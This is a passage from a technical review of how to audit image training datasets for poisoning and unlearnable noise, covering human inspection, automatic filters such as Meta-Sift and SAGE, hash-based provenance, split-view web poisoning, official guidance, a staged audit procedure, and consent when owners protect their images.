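The annotators also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. People are evidently good at noticing when a picture of a cat is labeled "dog", but they barely notice small changes to the picture itself. If the false positive rate was the same for the third type of attack, an annotator would flag about 96 of 1,000 images, at most 14 of them poisoned. Removing all 96 would lower the poisoned share of the dataset from 10% to about 9.5%.

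Unlearnable examples belong to the third type because they keep their correct labels, but all five attacks of that type in the study were backdoors. One used changes of up to 16/255, twice the usual budget for unlearnable noise, so inspectors would probably be no better at spotting error-minimising noise. They might be better at spotting poisons that exceed the usual budget, such as the one-pixel shortcut or heavy convolution-based blurring.

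CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and Zeng and colleagues note that people might perform differently with larger ones. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) suggests that higher resolution doesn't help much. In its study, 20 participants learned what backdoor triggers typically look like and then tried to pick the one poisoned image out of five. They chose wrongly nearly 80% of the time, about what guessing would give, on one low-resolution dataset and two high-resolution ones. This attack is again a backdoor, and it was designed to be invisible.

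Inspectors may do better if they have something to compare the images with. *Hide and Seek* (2022) groups auditors by what they know about the dataset, and one group could refer to benign images from it. However, that study used images altered to fool a trained model, not poisoned training data, and someone who receives a fully poisoned dataset has no benign images from it. They can still compare the images with one another. When the noise is class-wise, this is more promising than judging each image alone, because averaging all the images of a class can reveal a pattern too faint to see in any one of them.

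### Extracting a clean subset automatically

Since neither people nor the existing automatic methods could reliably find clean images, Zeng and colleagues built their own method, Meta-Sift. It assumes that a model trained on clean data will do badly on poisoned data. The method therefore looks for the part B of the dataset that makes the following sum as large as possible, where the network f has learned only from B:

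$$\sum_{i \notin B} \ell\big(f_{\theta(B)}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The sum is the total loss on the images outside B. Trying every possible split would take far too long, so the method approximates the search:

1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset for one pass.
2. Train it for a second pass together with a small network that gives each image a weight according to its loss. Images with low weights count for less in the classifier's training.
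3. Repeat this with several random starts.
4. Crop, rotate, flip and blur the images at random, and average the weights that each one receives.
5. Keep the images with the highest weights in each class.

On CIFAR-10, the method selected 1,000 images with no poisoned ones under each of the 12 attacks tested, in less than ten minutes of computing. Larger selections are less reliable. On a traffic-sign dataset with a backdoor that keeps the correct labels, precision stayed high for selections of up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data.

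None of the 12 attacks was an unlearnable example, and there is good reason to doubt that the method would work on one. It assumes that fewer than half of the images in each class are poisoned, but most unlearnable datasets are poisoned throughout. The method would still return 1,000 "clean" images from such a dataset. A recipient who used them as a trusted test set would get a near-perfect score, because those images carry the same noise as the rest of the dataset.

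Even on a half-poisoned dataset, the formula could favour the wrong half. A network trained on the clean half should classify images with error-minimising noise fairly well, so its loss on them would be low. A network trained on the poisoned half would fail on the clean images, so its loss would be very high. The formula rewards a high loss, so an exact search would select the poisoned half as B. The approximate search might behave differently because it starts by giving every image a high weight and stops early.

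In one experiment, the researchers took images from three attacks and added noise that lowers the loss of a cleanly trained network, much as error-minimising noise does. The poisoned images received higher weights than before, but the 1,000 highest-weighted images were still all clean, which is mildly reassuring. The poisoned images also carried wrong labels or backdoor triggers, though, so the result doesn't show what would happen with the noise alone.

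### Learning from a few verified poisons

*SAGE* takes a different approach to the shortage of trusted data. Its verified set contains poisoned images as well as clean ones, and on CIFAR-10 it has just 22 images: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. A network trained on CIFAR-100 turns each image into a list of features. The method then calculates a poison score for each remaining image i from its similarity to every verified image j:

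$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here s is the cosine similarity between the features of the two images, g is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and τ controls how much extra weight the most similar images get. The score is a weighted share of poison among the verified images, and the method removes any image that scores 0.5 or more. The method fits nothing to the 22 images, which are too few to train a classifier on. A pass over 50,000 images takes four minutes once the feature network is ready.

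The researchers tested seven attacks that keep the correct labels. Three were targeted attacks, each aimed at one chosen image, and four were backdoors. They poisoned about 1% of the CIFAR-10 images. For the targeted attacks, the method found between 480 and 500 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, so 35% to 51% of the images it removed were clean (the false discovery rate). These made up about 1% or less of all the clean images. The researchers tried one attack on TinyImageNet, where the method found only 126 of 250 poisoned images.

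Filtering worked less well against backdoors. It cut the success rate of one, Narcissus, from 91% to 13%, but reduced another's only from 94% to 46%.

These results probably don't carry over to unlearnable examples unless the method is changed. The two verified poisons in the CIFAR-10 tests came from the single class that the attacker had altered. Unlearnable noise usually covers every class, and two poisoned frog images are a poor reference for recognising a poisoned truck image. The features may also contain little trace of the noise, because the network that produces them was trained on clean images to group pictures by content. The researchers warn that the method could fail if poisoned images don't resemble one another. They also didn't test it with a poisoned image among the verified clean ones.

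Someone also has to find the first poisoned images. *SAGE* relies on a forensic expert for this, because quick visual screening misses most of them. For unlearnable examples, an auditor could instead take trusted images of every class and poison them with published code. That would remove the need for an expert but limit the search to poisons that resemble those the auditor can already make.

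## Provenance records and where detection fits among them

All the checks so far look for traces of poison in the images or in a model trained on them. A provenance record instead documents where the data came from, who changed it and whether it has changed since. An auditor can verify parts of the record without training a model. The auditor can also use it to find poisons that nobody has seen before, but only if someone added them after the record began.

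### What each kind of record establishes

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing one pixel value by a single step produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code under a modern hash function such as SHA-256. Comparing a file's current hash with an earlier one therefore reveals any noise added in between, including noise too faint for any detector described here to find. A digital signature ties a hash to whoever holds a secret key. Content credentials are signed metadata attached to a picture or other media file, where the maker can declare the file's origin and edits. Source documentation is a written account of how someone collected and processed the data.

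| Record | What a valid one establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one hashed | Who made the file, and what happened to it earlier |
| Digital signature | The holder of the key approved this version | Whether that person poisoned it, or lost the key to someone else |
| Content credentials | What the signers declared about origin and edits | Whether the declarations are true and complete |
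| Source documentation | What the supplier claims about collection and processing | Whether the claims are true |

None of these records shows that a model can learn from the data. A publisher can add error-minimising noise to every image, hash the results and sign the list of hashes, and the record will pass every check.

A record is more useful if it starts earlier. Suppose it includes the original camera files, and the supplier says the only later step was shrinking them. The auditor can repeat that step and subtract the result from the delivered images. If the software reproduces the step exactly, any difference is an undeclared change. The comparison would expose even autoregressive noise, because it uses clean copies, which are unavailable to every other method. It would still miss noise that someone added before recording the originals.

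### Web datasets whose contents change

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years later. By then a domain name may have expired, and whoever buys it can serve any picture at the listed address, under the caption already in the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) study this attack in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They call it split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the user see different data.

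The table gives the share of images on expired domains in six of the datasets they examined, and the minimum share an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on domains.

| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
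| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

For $60, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. To find out whether anyone still downloads such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. (They served only error messages.)

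The researchers propose that the maintainer publish a SHA-256 hash of each image and that the download software discard any file that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, have since added hashes, and the researchers wrote an option for checking them in the most popular downloader. Hashes only protect people who check them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but nearly all third-party download scripts for them ignored the hashes.

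Checking hashes also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have kept only a third of the dataset. Websites routinely resize and re-encode pictures, so a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed noticeably within nine months of its release. A review of a few thousand of the domains that hosted them, including the 700 with the most changes, found nothing that appeared malicious.

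A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of the data. Carlini and colleagues reject it because an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash. Unlearnable examples might match without any special design, since a perceptual hash is meant to ignore changes as slight as noise within 8/255.

The same study describes a second attack, on datasets made from periodic copies of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia copies its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before its turn, and the copy keeps the edit even if a moderator soon removes it from the live page. The researchers estimate that this could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia and between 0.95% and 25.3% of the other language editions they studied, though they expect blocks and limits on editing to keep real attacks well below that.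 Holding each copy back for a day to include moderators' corrections would remove most of the bad edits. However, the delay only helps if a moderator notices the edits, which is unlikely when they are designed to be invisible.

### Which suppliers could poison enough

These shares are large enough for some attacks. Carlini and colleagues simulated replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and the trained model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. By contrast, most unlearnable examples do little harm to overall accuracy even at a poison ratio of 20%, which is 2,000 times the share that $60 buys. Even someone who bought every expired domain in PubFig would control only 6.48% of the images.

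An outsider with a few domains is therefore an unlikely source of this kind of poisoning. The suppliers who matter most handle most of the images. They could be the seller of a finished dataset, the host of a ready-made copy, or the contractor who resizes and labels everything. Someone who supplies a small share of the dataset but nearly all of one class also belongs in this group, because concentrated poison can ruin that class. In FaceScrub, 0.61% is about 600 photographs. Those could hardly affect the whole dataset, but they might include most of the pictures of a few people, since an attacker can choose domains by the names in the captions.

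Hash checks are least effective against these suppliers. Carlini and colleagues state that their defences assume honest maintainers, curators and downloaders. They also suggest public logs of what each maintainer distributes, which would stop a maintainer from quietly giving different users different data. But a maintainer who gave everyone the same poisoned dataset would still have a consistent log.

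### What official guidance recommends

Six government agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the most detailed official advice on this subject, *AI Data Security* (2025), with a centre within the US National Security Agency as lead author. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (22 May 2025), recommends it to defence suppliers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

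Much of the advice is about provenance. Curators should publish a hash for every raw item, and users should check the hashes on download and discard any items that don't match. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision, and a signed ledger that nobody can rewrite should record all changes. If someone permanently crops or resizes an image, the new version should be a separate entry that documents the change. An auditor could use these entries to repeat the processing steps as described above.

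The agencies are much vaguer about poisoning itself. They recommend checking "as much as possible" that a dataset contains nothing malicious before accepting it, and asking suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material. They mention anomaly detection, filtering and statistical checks, but name no particular detector and set no acceptable error rate. They call it "currently impractical" to prescribe precise filtering methods for the web-scale data behind large general-purpose models. Ideally, they write, suppliers should provide evidence, such as test results, that their filtering works.

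The US standards institute NIST (2025) says in its guide to attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2e2025, that availability poisoning is usually detectable from standard performance measures such as accuracy, because it degrades a model so much. For unlearnable examples, that holds only if the recipient measures performance on clean data. NIST adds that finding the problem only during testing may be less desirable than preventing it during training.

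NIST's guide describes families of methods for preventing poisoning by removing suspicious items before training. One method it names, Region of Non-Interest (RONI), excludes an item if adding it to the training data lowers the model's accuracy. RONI seems poorly suited to unlearnable examples, since a single one has almost no effect on accuracy. The guide's sections on poisoning and supply chains don't give an acceptable error rate.

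Both documents rely on poisoned items differing from normal ones. If every image in a dataset carries the noise, no image stands out because of it, so a search for outliers won't detect it. Someone could follow either document carefully and still accept a fully poisoned dataset, unless they also tested a model on independent data.

### Testing each source separately

Provenance records also make the detectors more useful. Suppose five suppliers each contribute 10,000 images to a pool, and one of them has poisoned everything it sent. Only 20% of the pool is poisoned, a ratio at which the −0.5 brightness shift usually misses poisons that it catches easily when they cover every image. An auditor who knows which images came from which supplier can test each delivery alone and turn a hard case into an easy one. (The published results come from 50,000 images, so results for 10,000 may differ somewhat.)

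Testing each source separately takes little extra computation if the auditor trains for the same number of passes, because each image is still used once per pass. But the sources must be large, because a linear model can memorise a small one whether or not it is poisoned. Merging small sources brings back the original problem, since clean images can dilute the poisoned ones. The shift test stops working when the poison ratio falls below about 42%, so it should catch a poisoned source merged with one clean source of equal size, but it would usually miss a poisoned source merged with two clean sources of that size.

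A supplier could evade the test by mixing clean images into the delivery. But if the supplier provides a fifth of the pool and keeps the poison below 40% of its delivery, less than 8% of the pool is poisoned, which is too little for most known poisons to lower overall accuracy. Spreading the poison over many small accounts would work better. The auditor can counter this by grouping accounts that share an owner, an upload date or a processing tool, if the records include those details.

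The main cost is in false alarms. If a test flags 5% of clean sources and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 clean sources is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{50} \approx 92\%$$

The auditor should expect two or three false alarms. If another source is poisoned and the test catches it, only about 29% of the alarms will be true. The table gives the chance of at least one false alarm for other combinations.

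| Clean sources tested | 5% false positive rate | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 87% | 18% |

Testing ten classes separately within each of 50 sources would mean 500 tests and about 25 false alarms at the 5% rate.

The textbook remedy is to make each test strict enough to keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%. With 50 sources, that means each test can flag only about 0.1% of clean ones. To show with 95% confidence that a test is that reliable, an auditor would have to run it on almost 3,000 clean datasets without a false alarm, and nobody has that many.

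It is more practical to use the quick test to choose which sources to examine next. If a trusted-set check wrongly fails 1% of clean sources, and its errors are independent of the quick test's, the chance that at least one of the 50 clean sources fails both is about 2.5%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a clean source with a strong natural shortcut could easily fail both.

An auditor can also compare the sources with one another. If 49 readings lie between 45% and 55% and one is 99%, the gap is far more informative than the 70% bound. This works only if most sources are clean and of similar size and content. One supplier of plain product photographs would also stand out among 49 suppliers of street scenes, even if its data were clean.

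### An audit in order

These checks work best in an order that puts the cheapest first and lets each one narrow the next.

1. **Integrity.** Check every hash and signature, against values obtained separately from the data, since someone who can replace the files on a server can usually replace a list of hashes stored beside them. Discard the mismatches or keep them apart as a separate source.
2. **Grouping by source.** Sort the images by supplier, domain, upload batch and processing step. Note any source that provides most of a class.
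3. **Cheap tests.** Run the two-layer network and the brightness shift on each group that is large enough, with a bound from comparable clean data. Compare the groups' readings as well as their verdicts.
4. **Trusted-set check.** For each flagged source, and for any that is too important to accept on a cheap test alone, train the intended model on that source and score it on independent clean images. Train another model on the same number of images from an unflagged source for comparison.
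5. **Decision.** Accept the data, accept it without some sources, or hold it and question the supplier.

In step 4, comparing a model trained on the whole pool with one trained without the suspect source would show very little, because accuracy barely changes when a fifth of the pool is poisoned.

The most useful question to ask a supplier is whether the original files still exist. An honest supplier whose data are simply easy to classify can send a sample of the originals, and the auditor can subtract them from the supplied versions to look for added perturbations. Failure to provide originals doesn't prove poisoning by itself, since many people delete them to save space, but it's a reasonable ground for leaving out a flagged source.

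### What the audit report should state

"The dataset passed" is almost useless to a later reader. A report should let someone else repeat the audit and work out what it could have missed. It should give:

- the hash of the exact version audited, the share of files that failed the integrity check and what happened to them
- the groups, their sizes and the total number of tests, including those that raised no alarm
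- each test's network, augmentation, number of training passes and detection bound, and the clean datasets behind that bound
- the actual readings, with the known poisons and poison ratios that the same set-up caught and missed
- the origin and size of the trusted set, and the scores of both the suspect and the comparison model
- the number of clean images that any filtering removed, and the accuracy of a model trained on what remained
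- the licence status of each source, and anything the auditor didn't test.

Filtering results need this much detail because a detection score alone can mislead. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) compares audits for a backdoor planted by changing only the labels. One detector had a slightly larger area under the ROC curve than another (0.959 against 0.951), but the backdoor succeeded 67.3% of the time in the model trained after it filtered the data, compared with 25.7% for the other. In a separate comparison, at settings that caught 90% of the poison, one audit removed 69 clean images and another removed 8,555. The ranking of the audits also reversed once the attacker knew which one the defender was using, which is a good reason not to tell suppliers the exact test in advance. The attack is different from unlearnable noise, but the weakness is in how people score detectors,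 so it could well affect detectors of unlearnable noise too.

The verdict should be as narrow as the evidence. For example, the readings could support "we found no sign of the 12 poisons we tried, at ratios above 60% of any source with at least 10,000 images", but not "the dataset contains no poison".

### When the owner added the noise

When a detector correctly flags this noise, the recipient may be at fault, because the owner may have added it to stop others from training on the images without permission. Zhang and colleagues, in the *SoK* review, call the owner the defender and anyone who trains without permission the adversary. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a different group, uses "protector" and "adversary" in the same way. By these definitions, a recipient who detects the noise, removes it and trains on the images without permission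 is the adversary.

Overcoming the protection is often technically easy. The *SoK* review calls it fragile under common training methods, and Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, trained a network to 80.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 protected by error-minimising noise. Successful purification is therefore not evidence that the recipient may use the result.

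The auditor should check consent and the licence before anyone tries to purify the images. Purification removes what may be the only sign that the owner objected, and the cleaned copies can then spread to people who never saw that sign. If permission is missing, the work was also wasted. The auditor has to trace consent back to the person who took or appears in the photographs, because a supplier can sell a dataset in good faith under a licence from a website whose users never agreed to it. Content credentials may help identify whom to ask.

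Legal duties vary, and the presence of noise doesn't determine what they are. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish summaries of their training content and to respect machine-readable copyright reservations. They also cite lawsuits over training on images without permission, such as *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Faint noise with no accompanying notice is a poor way to express a reservation because software detects it unreliably, but finding it is still a good reason to stop and ask whether the images may be used.

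An auditor who checks licences only after a detection test raises an alarm would miss most owners who object. If a photographer has 200 protected pictures in a pool of 50,000, they make up 0.4% of the pool. That share is far too small for a whole-dataset test to detect, and 200 images are too few to test separately. The auditor should check licences for every source, including those that pass the detection test.

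If the owner agrees to training, purification is usually unnecessary, because the owner can send the unaltered originals. These have no added noise and avoid the damage that purification does to the pictures.
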